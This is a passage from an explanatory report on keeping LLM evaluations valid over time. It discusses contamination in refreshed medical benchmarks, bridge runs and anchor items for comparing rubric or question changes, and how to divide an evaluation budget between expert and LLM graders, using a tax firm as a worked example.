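2. The Validator checks that the question is a genuine medical one, that the account has more than half of the facts needed to answer it, and that the advice agrees with published evidence. It discards the case if the evidence contradicts any of the advice.
3. The Controller compares every detail with the original thread, in case an earlier agent invented something, and writes up the case.

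Another model derives rubrics from the advice, with about six criteria each. Yan and colleagues tested 38 models on the first 2,756 cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *LiveClin* from newly published case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. They sampled 2,150 reports from the first half of 2025 across 72 groups of diseases. One model turned each report into a short scenario with three to six multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from first visit to long-term care. A second model criticised the questions until they passed or had failed ten times, and a third rejected any case that still looked flawed. A team of 239 physicians reviewed the rest, with a second physician checking each reviewer's verdicts. The final set has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions. A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question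 correctly, and the best model did so in 35.7% of cases. Wang and colleagues replace the whole set every January and July and retest the existing models.

For BRIE, Cahoon and colleagues asked clinicians to check the question generator instead of every edition of the test. A model extracted dated facts from a patient's older notes, then read the hospital admission note and wrote questions that the admitting clinician might ask, with answers based only on the older facts. Fifteen physicians reviewed 675 of these questions, with two physicians reviewing each one. They judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant and 92% of the answers consistent with the patient's records. Cahoon and colleagues removed the weaker items and kept 508. They later ran the same generator on the records of 100 patients admitted in 2026 and got 1,000 new questions, which no clinician checked.

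| | LiveMedBench | LiveClin | BRIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of new items** | Online medical threads | Published case reports | Hospital records |
| **Renewal** | Weekly | Every January and July | Whenever someone reruns the generator; once so far |
| **Clinicians' check** | A sample of 50 cases | Every case in each edition | First edition only |
| **Old items** | Stay in the set | Leave the set | Form a separate edition |

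### What a drop after the training cutoff means

Yan and colleagues report that 32 of their 38 models (84%) scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff, which the models can't have memorised. They take this to confirm that contamination is a widespread risk.

The 84% comes from comparing each model's score on the newer cases with its score on the full set, which includes those cases. This makes the difference between newer and older cases look smaller than it is. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi K2. If a quarter of the cases were newer than its cutoff, its score on them would be 5.3 points below its score on the older ones.

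However, 32 models are much weaker evidence than 32 independent experiments, because the models answered many of the same recent cases. One unusually hard batch would lower nearly all their scores together. Some models also had few newer cases to answer. Yan and colleagues date one of them, Baichuan M3, to January 2026, the same month as the most recent cases they describe.

Wang and colleagues found a larger drop in a pilot study for LiveClin, with 200 cases from each half-year between early 2023 and early 2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. With groups of this size, a 10-point difference has a 95% range of about 0 to 20 points. Physicians did not review the pilot questions, so faulty ones may also have affected the result.

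A drop of this kind has at least three possible explanations:

- **Contamination.** The model saw the older cases in training. It need not have seen the test itself, since LiveClin's case reports and LiveMedBench's threads were public before anyone made questions from them.
- **New knowledge.** The newer cases depend on a treatment or guideline that did not exist when the training data ended.
- **Harder cases.** The newer patients have rarer or more complicated problems, or the questions about them are less clear.

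The right response to a lower score on the refreshed test depends on the cause. If the old test was contaminated, the old score was too high. If the model lacks new knowledge, giving it current documents may help. If the new cases are harder, there may be nothing wrong with the model.

Comparing models with different cutoffs helps to isolate the difficulty of the cases. Suppose two models answer the same two batches:

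| | Cases from early 2024 | Cases from early 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A (training data ends in mid-2024)** | 40% | 33% | −7 points |
| **Model B (training data ends in mid-2025)** | 44% | 41% | −3 points |

Both batches appeared before model B's cutoff, so its 3-point drop suggests that the 2025 cases are somewhat harder. That difference in difficulty would not explain the other 4 points of model A's drop. The comparison is imperfect because the older cases have had more time to spread across the web, so model B may have seen more copies of them.

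Separating contamination from new knowledge takes a different experiment. Yan and colleagues gave six models a search tool for medical evidence and tested them on cases from January 2026. Results for four of the models were:

| | Full set, no search | January 2026 cases, no search | January 2026 cases, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| **Grok 4.1** | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
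| **GLM-4.5** | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

Searching recovered all of the drop for Qwen3-14B but only about a seventh of it for GPT-5.2. Yan and colleagues conclude that gaps in knowledge explain part of the failure on new cases. But they did not give the models the search tool on older cases. If searching helps just as much on those, the January result is not evidence about new knowledge in particular.

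Their error analysis also suggests that missing knowledge is not the main problem. GPT-4.1 classified the causes of failure in each leading model's 100 worst cases, and attributed 35–48% of the errors to ignoring patient details and at most about 8% to gaps in knowledge. These cases could be of any date, though, so the causes might differ among the newest ones.

The drops are therefore good evidence that a score on old cases can overstate how well a model handles new ones, but they are not good evidence that contamination is the reason. Renewing the test also gives only temporary protection, because the next models can train on this year's cases. The LiveMedBench preprint has "contamination-free" in its title. Cahoon and colleagues cite a later conference version that has "contamination-limited" instead, which is more accurate.

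### Checking each new edition

A procedure that continually adds test items can also introduce faulty ones. Yan and colleagues asked two physicians to check 50 of LiveMedBench's cases, fewer than 2% of the total. The test covers 38 specialties, so the sample averaged little more than one case per specialty.

The two physicians approved about 98% of the patients' accounts and of the advice, but one rejected 4% of the 292 criteria and the other rejected 9%. At those rates, about 700 to 1,500 of the full set's 16,702 criteria would be invalid. That may be acceptable when comparing models whose scores are far apart, but it is too many to make a difference of one or two points reliable, particularly if the faulty criteria favour one model.

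The sample also can't show whether next year's cases will be as good. For example, physicians in these communities might start drafting their replies with a language model. The pipeline would then turn that model's advice into criteria, and similar models would probably score better for reasons unrelated to patients. A small physician review of each month's new cases might catch this.

The same problem affects BRIE, whose clinicians validated the generator only once. Cahoon and colleagues tested the 2026 edition with one model, Qwen 3.5 27B. The model found an average of 73% of the reference facts in the original edition and 70% in the new one, across four ways of supplying the patient's notes. They argue from this result that the generator can keep producing tests of similar difficulty without clinicians.

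Their own data show that tests of similar difficulty can differ in quality. The model also found 73% of the facts in the original 675 questions, before clinicians' reviews led to the removal of a quarter of the questions. If removing the weaker questions had no visible effect on the score, a stable score can't establish that a new edition has few weak questions.

The generator could go out of date if the hospital changed how its doctors write notes, if clinicians began to ask about treatments that the instructions do not cover, or if the vendor withdrew Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that writes the questions. A replacement model would need its own check. A hospital could have clinicians review 100 random questions from each new edition. If they judged 84% relevant, as in the first edition, the 95% confidence interval would extend about seven points either way. A sample of this size would be enough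 to detect a serious decline in relevance, but not a slight one.

LiveClin has the most thorough review, but the evidence that its scores are stable is less convincing. Besides the public test, Wang and colleagues keep private monthly sets of 140 cases to detect contamination. They report that scores varied little and rankings stayed the same in July and August 2025. But with 140 cases, a score of 35% has a 95% confidence interval of about eight percentage points either way, so small changes are hard to detect.

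The reported monthly scores are also hard to explain. All nine models scored 1.3 or 1.4 points higher in July than on the public test, and 1.2 to 1.4 points lower in August. Independent samples of cases would rarely shift nine models' scores by almost the same amount. GPT-5's July score of 36.8% isn't possible for a single run on 140 cases, since 51 correct cases would give 36.4% and 52 would give 37.1%. Wang and colleagues may have adjusted or averaged the scores in some way they do not describe. Until they explain the calculation, the table is weak evidence of stability.

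### When a question has several good answers

A new edition's choice of reference answers can also change scores. Suppose a clinician asks about a patient's earlier infections. One reference answer might cover only the latest infection and its treatment, while another covers every infection in the past five years. Both are reasonable, but a model that gives one will lose points if it is graded against the other.

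Cahoon and colleagues measured how accepting more than one interpretation changes scores on 100 of BRIE's questions. A model proposed other interpretations, and four physicians accepted at least one more for 87 of the questions. The researchers then rescored the same responses against whichever acceptable reference each matched best, which raised the average share of reference facts found by 0.12. The best and worst systems kept their ranks, but one configuration of the Kimi K2.6 model moved from tenth to fourth.

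They conclude that a single reference answer understates what models can do. This is surely right when the question is open, but 0.12 is closer to an upper limit on the error than to its actual size. Choosing the best of several comparisons can only raise a score. The additional references also answered narrower questions, so a response might match one by luck. For example, a response with three of the original five facts scores 0.6, but it scores 1 against a narrower reference that contains only two of those three.

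Scores from different editions of a test may not be comparable if a new generator produces a different kind of reference answer. If its answers are narrower, every system's score may rise although no system has improved. An organisation can reduce this effect by using several reference answers in every edition, or by making each question specific enough to have one answer.

### Bridge runs when the criteria change

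The accounting firm already logs which versions of the rubric and grader it used for each memo, and it should report them with its scores. It might label a score of 82 "rubric 2, requests from spring 2026, grader 4", so readers know not to compare it directly with a 79 under rubric 3.

To compare them, the firm needs a bridge run, in which it grades the same outputs under the old and the new version. Suppose the old assistant's memos scored 82 out of 100 on the old rubric. The firm then tightens the rubric and introduces a new assistant, whose memos score 79. It appears to have lost 3 points. But when the firm regrades the old assistant's memos with the new rubric, they score only 74:

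| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Old assistant** | 82 | 74 |
| **New assistant** | Not yet graded | 79 |

The new assistant is therefore 5 points better on the new rubric. The old score of 82 came from an easier standard.

Adding the 8 points back to estimate the new assistant's score on the old rubric, which gives 87, works only if the rubric change lowers every assistant's score by the same amount. Suppose the main change was a new criterion that requires a citation for each conclusion. The old assistant seldom gave citations, but the new one usually does, so it loses fewer points. If the firm grades the new assistant's memos with the old rubric, the score might be 81.

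The new assistant would then be 1 point worse by the old standard and 5 points better by the new one, because it has gained on citations and lost slightly on something else. The firm should read the memos to find out what. If the firm had simply added 8 points, it would have reported a 5-point gain on both rubrics and missed the loss.

Both assistants should draft memos for the same client requests, so that differences in the requests' difficulty don't affect the comparison. If the law changed between spring and autumn, a memo that was correct in spring might fail a criterion based on the current rules. The firm can avoid this by judging each memo against the law at the date it was written for, or by leaving requests affected by the change out of the bridge run.

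A bridge run has a margin of error. Suppose the firm regrades 200 memos, and the difference between a memo's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the average difference is 15/√200, or about 1.1 points, so the 8-point gap has a 95% range of about 6 to 10. If the firm chains four such changes, with independent errors of the same size, the 95% range for the whole chain is about four points either way. Keeping old outputs and regrading them directly with the latest rubric is better than relying on a long chain.

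A new grader needs its own bridge run. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites a study in which the same responses got different scores when another LLM graded them. If the firm changes the rubric and the grader together, it can't tell which change moved the score. It should first grade the old memos with the new rubric and the old grader, then change the grader.

Some newer designs make this discipline harder to maintain. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how human a chatbot's conversation seems. Models derive a rubric from 50 examples scored by people, and revise it until the scores it produces largely match the human ones. The rubric then guides the writing of new test cases, and results on those cases expose weaknesses in the rubric. When the goal changes, people supply new examples.

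Lin and colleagues have a good reason for this design, since people's idea of natural conversation may change as chatbots improve. But if the cases and rubric both change in every version, nothing in the test stays constant, so anyone who wants to measure a trend has to save complete versions and run the same chatbots on each. Grading the old and new cases with both rubrics would separate the effect of changing the cases from the effect of changing the rubric.

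### Anchor items when the questions change

When the questions change, the firm has no old answers to regrade. The most direct solution is to run the old assistant on the new questions before the vendor withdraws its model. People taking exams, by contrast, usually can't sit every version. If the old assistant is no longer available, the firm can use anchor items, which are questions that stay in the test from one edition to the next.

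Educational testing has long relied on anchor items, which are questions shared between versions of an exam. One year's candidates may be stronger than the last, and one year's exam may be harder, so examiners can't separate the two effects from average scores alone. Because both groups answer the anchor items, examiners can estimate how much the groups differ and attribute the remaining difference in scores to the exams. They then adjust the scores to make them comparable, a process called equating. Methods such as the one in *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) do this for a series of exams and for groups that are not equivalent.

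Suppose the firm keeps 100 of its 400 questions as anchors and replaces the other 300:

| | Old assistant, spring test | New assistant, autumn test |
|---|---|---|
| **100 anchor questions** | 80 right | 84 right |
| **300 other questions (different each time)** | 240 right | 220 right |
| **Whole test** | 320/400 = 80% | 304/400 = 76% |

The overall score fell by 4 points, but the new assistant scored 4 points higher on the anchor questions, which both assistants answered. If the anchors are representative of the spring test, the new assistant would have scored about 84% on it, which makes the autumn test about 8 points harder.

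The estimate is rough because it depends on only 100 questions. If the new assistant got 10 anchors right that the old one got wrong, and got 6 wrong that the old one got right, two equally good assistants would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. The firm can reasonably say that the fall in the overall score is not evidence of decline, but it can't yet say that the new assistant is better.

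Equating also assumes that the anchors have not changed. The firm should therefore choose them from its 280 stable questions and still recheck their labels. Contamination is a greater danger for anchors than for other items because anchors stay in use longer. Suppose 5 of the anchors that the old assistant failed have leaked, and the new assistant gets them right only for that reason. Without the leak, it would have got 79 right instead of 84. The apparent gain of 4 points is then really a loss of 1, and the leak also makes the firm overestimate how hard the new questions are.

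*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) links editions through the anchors as a group, so individual anchors can change in difficulty as long as the set as a whole does not. Small shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, but shifts that mostly go one way would distort the result, so the method filters the anchors before using them.

An anchor can also favour models from one developer. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for questions that are easier or harder for a family of models than its general ability would predict. The paper uses this check to study close rankings rather than links between test editions, but it would also suit anchors. If the firm changes vendors, anchor questions that favour the new vendor's models would make the new assistant look better than it is.

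An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, offers an independent check because the firm can run the same copy with the same instructions on every edition. That copy never changes, so it can't learn leaked questions, and any change in its score beyond chance variation must come from the test or how the firm runs or grades it. Cahoon and colleagues used such a model for BRIE. The model's score fell from 73% to 70%, which suggests that the 2026 edition is about 3 points harder, at least for this model.

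LiveClin has no anchor items because every edition is entirely new, so it depends on the models that Wang and colleagues retest. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains why this can work well. Specialists in educational testing link exams through common questions or common candidates, and language models can serve as common candidates because they can answer every question. But vendors withdraw old models or update them under the same name, so the retested group should include some open-weight models.

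### Linking scores across many tests

Researchers have extended these ideas to tests that are not editions of the same test. *GIM* (2026) points out that 70% on easy questions is not the same achievement as 70% on hard ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, accounts for this by estimating question difficulty and candidate ability together.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a similar method to whole tests. They assume that the score of model m on test b follows this formula:

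score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A model that scores 50% on a test of difficulty 2 therefore has a capability of 2, while one that scores 50% on a test of difficulty 3 has a capability of 3. The two models can be compared even though they took different tests.

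Ho and colleagues estimated each test's difficulty using models that took several tests. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer tests because these models provide few links between tests. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

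The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Claude models did better than the formula predicts on a coding test and worse on a test with images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Some scores also came from outside sources that tested models under different conditions. The scale is useful for following general progress over years but is a poor basis for choosing between two assistants for tax work, where a particular strength may matter more than the average.

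Results on two versions of the same test may not differ by a constant factor. Costa compared seven AI systems' scores on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of task a system can complete half the time. If the new version had multiplied every score by the same factor, the slope relating the two sets of scores on a logarithmic scale would be 1. The estimate was 1.21, with a 95% range from 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a system with twice another's time horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one.

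Costa also compared six models on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was close to 1 on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but 1.31 on ordinary percentages. Whether a simple adjustment seems to work can therefore depend on how the analyst expresses the scores. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would require 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, so the samples are too small to settle the matter.

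The accounting firm will never have that many assistants, but it can use more than one in a bridge run. If a new rubric lowers a strong assistant's score by 4 points and a weak one's by 12, no single correction will work for both. The firm should include a weak, a middling and a strong system, preferably from different developers, and grade each under both versions. If their scores change by clearly different amounts, the firm should start a new trend line with the new version and show the scores from both versions beside it.

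## What each approach costs and how to divide a budget

Specialists do most of the work described so far, and they could spend those hours on clients or patients instead. A budget should therefore separate expert time from computing, and one-off costs from those that recur monthly or with each new version.

### Hyperscribe's accounts

Shah and colleagues published figures of this kind for Hyperscribe, the medical note-taking product. At $100 an hour for clinicians, they come to:

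| Item | When it arises | Computing | Clinicians' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing 823 cases | Once | $320 | None |
| Clinicians' rubrics | Once | None | 919 hours, or $91,900 |
| A model's rubrics, one per case | Once | $14 | None |
| Writing and scoring the notes | Every version | About $3,600 | None |

Computing for all seven versions cost about $25,000, so clinicians' time made up 78% of the total. The company would have to test about 26 versions before computing cost as much as the clinicians' time. The clinicians' work meant the company could score every new version without asking them again. Having clinicians read each of the 57,610 notes for five minutes instead would have taken 4,800 hours.

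These savings apply only to a fixed test, because a rubric written for one visit can't be reused to grade the next.

Shah and colleagues estimate that a clinician's rubric costs about $29.50, for 17.7 minutes of work. They get this by dividing the 919 hours by 3,108 accepted rubrics, but the company used only 1,646 of them, so each rubric in use cost about $56. A team that stopped at two accepted rubrics per case might avoid some of the surplus but would still pay for the rejected drafts.

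### What the price of a generated rubric leaves out

OpenAI's o3 model wrote its rubrics for about $0.02 each, less than a thousandth of the $29.50 for a clinician's rubric. However, the $29.50 also covers reading the case, picking the best and worst notes, and confirming that the rubric tells them apart. That last check was not done for the generated rubrics. Five minutes of clinician review would raise the cost of each generated rubric to about $8.35, and a clinician's rubric would then cost only three and a half times as much.

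The comparison also depends on how good the cheap rubrics are. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) ranked the ten notes for each case by their scores on each rubric, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. This is the share of pairs of notes that two rubrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

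| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Median tau between a clinician's and a generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, a generated rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did. But about two-thirds of the change from earlier versions came from clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Shah and colleagues explain that most of the later notes were good, which made them harder to rank. They attribute the rest of the change to improvement in the generated rubrics, but those rubrics can't literally have improved, because o3 wrote one per case and the same 823 were used for all seven versions, with only the notes changing.

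The standard is also low, since a tau of 0.44 means that two rubrics put about 72% of pairs in the same order if there are no ties. Every rubric also had to include one criterion on completeness and one against repetition, which probably raised both kinds of agreement. o3's instructions limited its criteria to how faithfully a note recorded the visit, while clinicians could also write criteria about safety and the choice of treatment. A generated rubric could leave out a safety criterion and still rank most notes much as a clinician would.

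Shah and colleagues recommend using generated rubrics for broad routine testing and keeping enough clinician-written rubrics to check the generated ones against. They leave the right mix to further research. Using cheap generated rubrics this way seems sensible, as long as an expert reviews the ones for cases where a missed error could do harm.

### A budget for the tax firm

The accounting firm can make a similar calculation. Suppose its specialists cost $100 an hour, and it uses an LLM to grade all 2,200 memos and 800 of the assistant's short answers each month, for a total of 3,000 outputs.

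| Work | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building the fixed set | 400 items × 2 specialists × 15 minutes | $20,000 once |
| Relabelling time-sensitive items | 120 items × 2 specialists × 15 minutes | $6,000 a year |
| Specialists grade live outputs monthly | 200 outputs × 10 minutes × 12 | $40,000 a year |
| The same, but quarterly | 200 outputs × 10 minutes × 4 | $13,300 a year |
| LLM grader | 3,000 outputs × $0.05 × 12 | $1,800 a year |

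The firm would spend $61,800 in the first year and $47,800 in each later year with monthly grading, or about $35,100 and $21,100 with quarterly grading. The fixed set is expensive to build but cheap to use, since grading another version's 400 answers at $0.05 each costs $20.

The assumed $0.05 per LLM judgement is in line with other figures. Hyperscribe's scoring cost about $10,000 for 216,000 note-rubric pairs, or just under $0.05 a pair. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives a range of roughly $0.01 to $0.05 per LLM judgement, and $1 or more per human one. But $1 buys only 36 seconds of a tax specialist's time. At ten minutes per memo, each specialist judgement costs the firm $16.67, over 300 times as much as an LLM judgement.

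To see which assumption matters most, the firm can change one at a time and compare the result with the $47,800 it would spend in a later year:

| Change | New yearly cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists cost $200 an hour | $93,800 | +$46,000 |
| Grading an output takes 20 minutes | $87,800 | +$40,000 |
| Specialists grade 400 outputs a month | $87,800 | +$40,000 |
| Relabelling an item takes 30 minutes | $53,800 | +$6,000 |
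| The LLM grader costs $0.10 an output | $49,600 | +$1,800 |
| Specialists grade quarterly | $21,100 | −$26,700 |

The hourly cost has the largest effect because it applies to both kinds of expert work. It can be far more than $100 in some fields. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, the same plan would cost about $232,000 a year. The firm has little control over the rate, but it can decide how many live outputs its specialists read.

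Computing could become a larger share of the budget. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running tests on leading models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as the models do more reasoning before they answer. They cite one run of nine tests on nine models that cost $40,000, but their own daily test costs less than $50. If the firm's grader became ten times as expensive, it would cost $18,000 a year, less than half the cost of monthly grading by specialists.

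The firm can save on relabelling by using the sources it recorded for each label to find the items a new law affects. If the law affects 36 items, two specialists can relabel those for $1,800 instead of relabelling all 120. The budget leaves out the cost of removing clients' details from the logged questions, writing the memo rubric, and investigating alarms. Settling 32 disputed labels at 15 minutes each would add $800.

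### Monthly or quarterly grading

Quarterly grading saves $26,700 a year but delays the discovery of a decline. If quality falls at a random moment, the next sample is on average half a month away with monthly grading and a month and a half away with quarterly grading. At 2,200 memos a month, a drop of ten percentage points in the share of acceptable memos would mean that about 220 more unacceptable memos reach clients during the extra month.

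If the firm expects one such fall a year, and assumes that the next sample reveals it and that the firm fixes it immediately, monthly grading costs about $120 per bad memo avoided. That is too much if a colleague can correct a bad memo in ten minutes, but cheap if the memo costs a client a $1,000 penalty. The firm could also spread the quarterly budget over the year and grade 67 memos every month. It would learn no more in total, but it could notice a very large fall sooner.

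### How many expert labels to buy

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many expert labels an LLM grader can save if it grades everything and experts grade a random part. Kim's formula can take this form:

1/T = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

T is the number of expert labels needed for the target precision without an LLM grader. N is the number of outputs the LLM grades, n is the number experts still have to grade, and R² is the squared correlation between the LLM's grades and the experts' grades.

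For the tax firm, R² is 0.34 when 80% of memos are acceptable. With 2,200 LLM-graded memos, about 136 expert labels give the same precision as 200 expert labels alone. Labelling 64 fewer memos each month saves about $12,800 a year, while the LLM grading costs $1,320. If a better grader raised R² to 0.7, specialists would have to label only 64 memos a month, which would save $27,200 a year.

Even with an unlimited number of LLM grades, n can't fall below T × (1 − R²), or 132 labels for the firm's present grader. Kim's method also needs an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If that estimate is too high, the organisation will buy too few expert labels.

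Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, provide a square-root rule for dividing a fixed budget between cheap and expensive grades. Similar reasoning applied to Kim's formula gives:

n/N = √[(1 − R²)/R² × price of an LLM grade / price of an expert grade]

Because the efficient split depends on the square root of the price ratio, a hundredfold difference in price justifies only a tenfold difference in the number of memos graded. At the firm's prices, specialists should grade about one memo in 13, or roughly 170 of the 2,200. The firm's plan to have them grade 200 is therefore close to the most efficient split.

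Landesberg and Narayan also tested their approach on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a system. With expensive labels on only 5% of the outputs, it ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. But the expensive labels came from GPT-5, and one of the five versions was deliberately unhelpful. The result supports the method but doesn't show that 5% would be enough with human experts.

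Their advice to buy some expert labels for every new version or period is better supported. A calibration learned from the ordinary version was badly wrong for the unhelpful one, and a small sample of new expert labels was enough to detect the error.

Specialists can label more of the outputs that the LLM grades badly, but in Kim's examples even the best split saves at most 12.9% of the labels compared with sampling every group at the same rate. The saving is barely 2% when the LLM is only somewhat better on one group. One example has two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best split takes 33 expert labels from the first and 61 from the second. A poor split, with 150 from the first and 45 from the second, needs twice as many labels for the same precision. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) similarly finds that the benefit of choosing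 which items to label depends partly on how unevenly the cheap grader's errors are spread. A small firm can reasonably start with a plain random sample.

### How teams evaluate in practice

Surveys suggest that most teams rely on people and that many do little systematic testing. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed systems and on 306 survey responses received between July and October 2025, 86 of which concerned systems in production or on trial with users.

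In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents with deployed systems used human review, 52% used an LLM grader and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 95% confidence interval around the 74% is about 15 percentage points either way. The researchers recruited participants largely through their own networks and events, and they warn against treating their figures as estimates of how common each practice is.

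Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trials that compared two versions. Two teams in regulated fields took months to collect and label their data. Every team that used an LLM grader combined it with human review. Some sent experts the outputs with uncertain grades and a random sample of the rest.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports a larger survey, with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025:

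| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Record what the agent does | 89% | 94% |
| Evaluate live outputs | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| Do no evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

In LangChain's survey, 52.4% of all respondents ran tests on fixed sets. Many more teams kept records than graded them, perhaps because software can do the recording. Of the respondents, 63% worked in technology, so accounting firms and hospitals may be quite different. LangChain also sells software for both recording and grading, and it gives no response rate for the survey.

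DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs*, a community survey from 2025–2026, found that 38% of respondents evaluated outputs manually, 17% automatically and 31% not at all. It gives no sample size, so it adds little to the other two.

Interviews give a better idea of what teams get for their money. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Fifteen worked with experts throughout development, and only three used LLM graders. Many could not turn their results into improvements because they could not tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, the document search or the model. A firm in that position would gain more from better logs than from grading another hundred memos.

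### Less visible costs

Protecting clients' privacy takes time. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. If staff spent two minutes checking that each output contained no client details before sending it to an outside grader, 3,000 outputs would take 100 hours a month, three times as long as the specialists' grading. The firm could instead automate the removal of client details, run a grader on its own computers, or use a vendor whose contract covers client data. Some surveyed teams had contracts that barred model providers from training on their users' data. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that organisations can't legally share without consent.

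Experts also get tired. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises teachers. The teaching experts reported fatigue with repetitive tasks, struggled to design evaluation criteria, and worried about how the project would use their knowledge. When expert time ran short, the team generated extra data and relied partly on an LLM grader. This is only one team, but its experience makes the tax firm's plan look optimistic, because the monthly grading would fill most of a working week if one specialist did it all. The firm also can't count on its specialists getting faster with practice, since only half of Hyperscribe's clinicians said that their time per case had fallen.

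Relying on one vendor's grader can also add costs. Pan and colleagues found that teams had tuned their instructions and evaluations to a particular model's behaviour, and some had to keep old models running because newer ones broke their systems. If the tax firm's vendor withdraws the grader, checking a replacement on the 200 memos already labelled would cost about $10. Without those labels, the firm would have to pay specialists $3,300 for new ones. It should therefore store the memos and labels somewhere that doesn't depend on the vendor.

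### Dividing the budget by setting

One of van der Maden and colleagues' participants said that evaluation should be "proportional to what is at stake". That is reasonable, but none of these studies compared organisations that divided the same budget differently and measured what happened to their users. Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the open questions. The rules below therefore rest partly on evidence and partly on judgement:

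| Setting | Where to spend | What supports the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rules | A fixed set, rerun after every change to the system, and a small live sample | Evidence that reruns catch faults; judgement about the size of the live sample |
| Changing rules | Relabelling as soon as a rule changes, and new items on the new rule | Evidence that outdated labels mislead; judgement about how much to spend |
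| Low harm | A modest random sample, spread over the year | Judgement |
| High harm | A larger monthly sample, and expert review of the riskiest outputs before anyone uses them | Judgement, though the value of finding errors sooner can be calculated |
| Small volume | Specialists read everything | Arithmetic |
| Large volume | An LLM grader for every output, and a random expert sample every month | Statistical theory and simulations |

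Even a small fixed set can catch a serious fault. When Commey added general advice to the instructions of one small model, it passed only 9 of 30 document-based questions, down from 26. Labelling 30 items at the tax firm's rates would cost $1,500. Commey suggests 50 to 200 items for a set that runs after every change, but this is a rule of thumb.

The right number of expert labels depends little on volume. A firm with 22,000 memos a month needs about as many as one with 2,200 to estimate its overall rate equally well. It needs more only if it wants separate results for more topics. A firm with 100 memos a month could have specialists read them all for $20,000 a year, and would not need an LLM grader.

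In high-harm settings, a random sample leaves too many dangerous errors undetected. If specialists find none in 200 memos, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 33 memos a month. Doubling the sample would halve that limit but cost another $40,000 a year. The firm would probably prevent more harm by using the money to check every memo on a subject such as large penalties before it goes out.

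The tax firm works under changing rules and produces many memos, and errors in them would mostly cause moderate harm. If it had to halve its yearly budget, it could relabel only the 36 affected items ($1,800), keep the LLM grader ($1,800), and have specialists grade 100 random memos a month ($20,000), for a total of $23,600. Combined with the LLM grades, the 100 labels would be as informative as about 148 labels alone, compared with 290 under the full plan. The firm would still get fresh labels every month, but it would often miss a ten-point fall at first.
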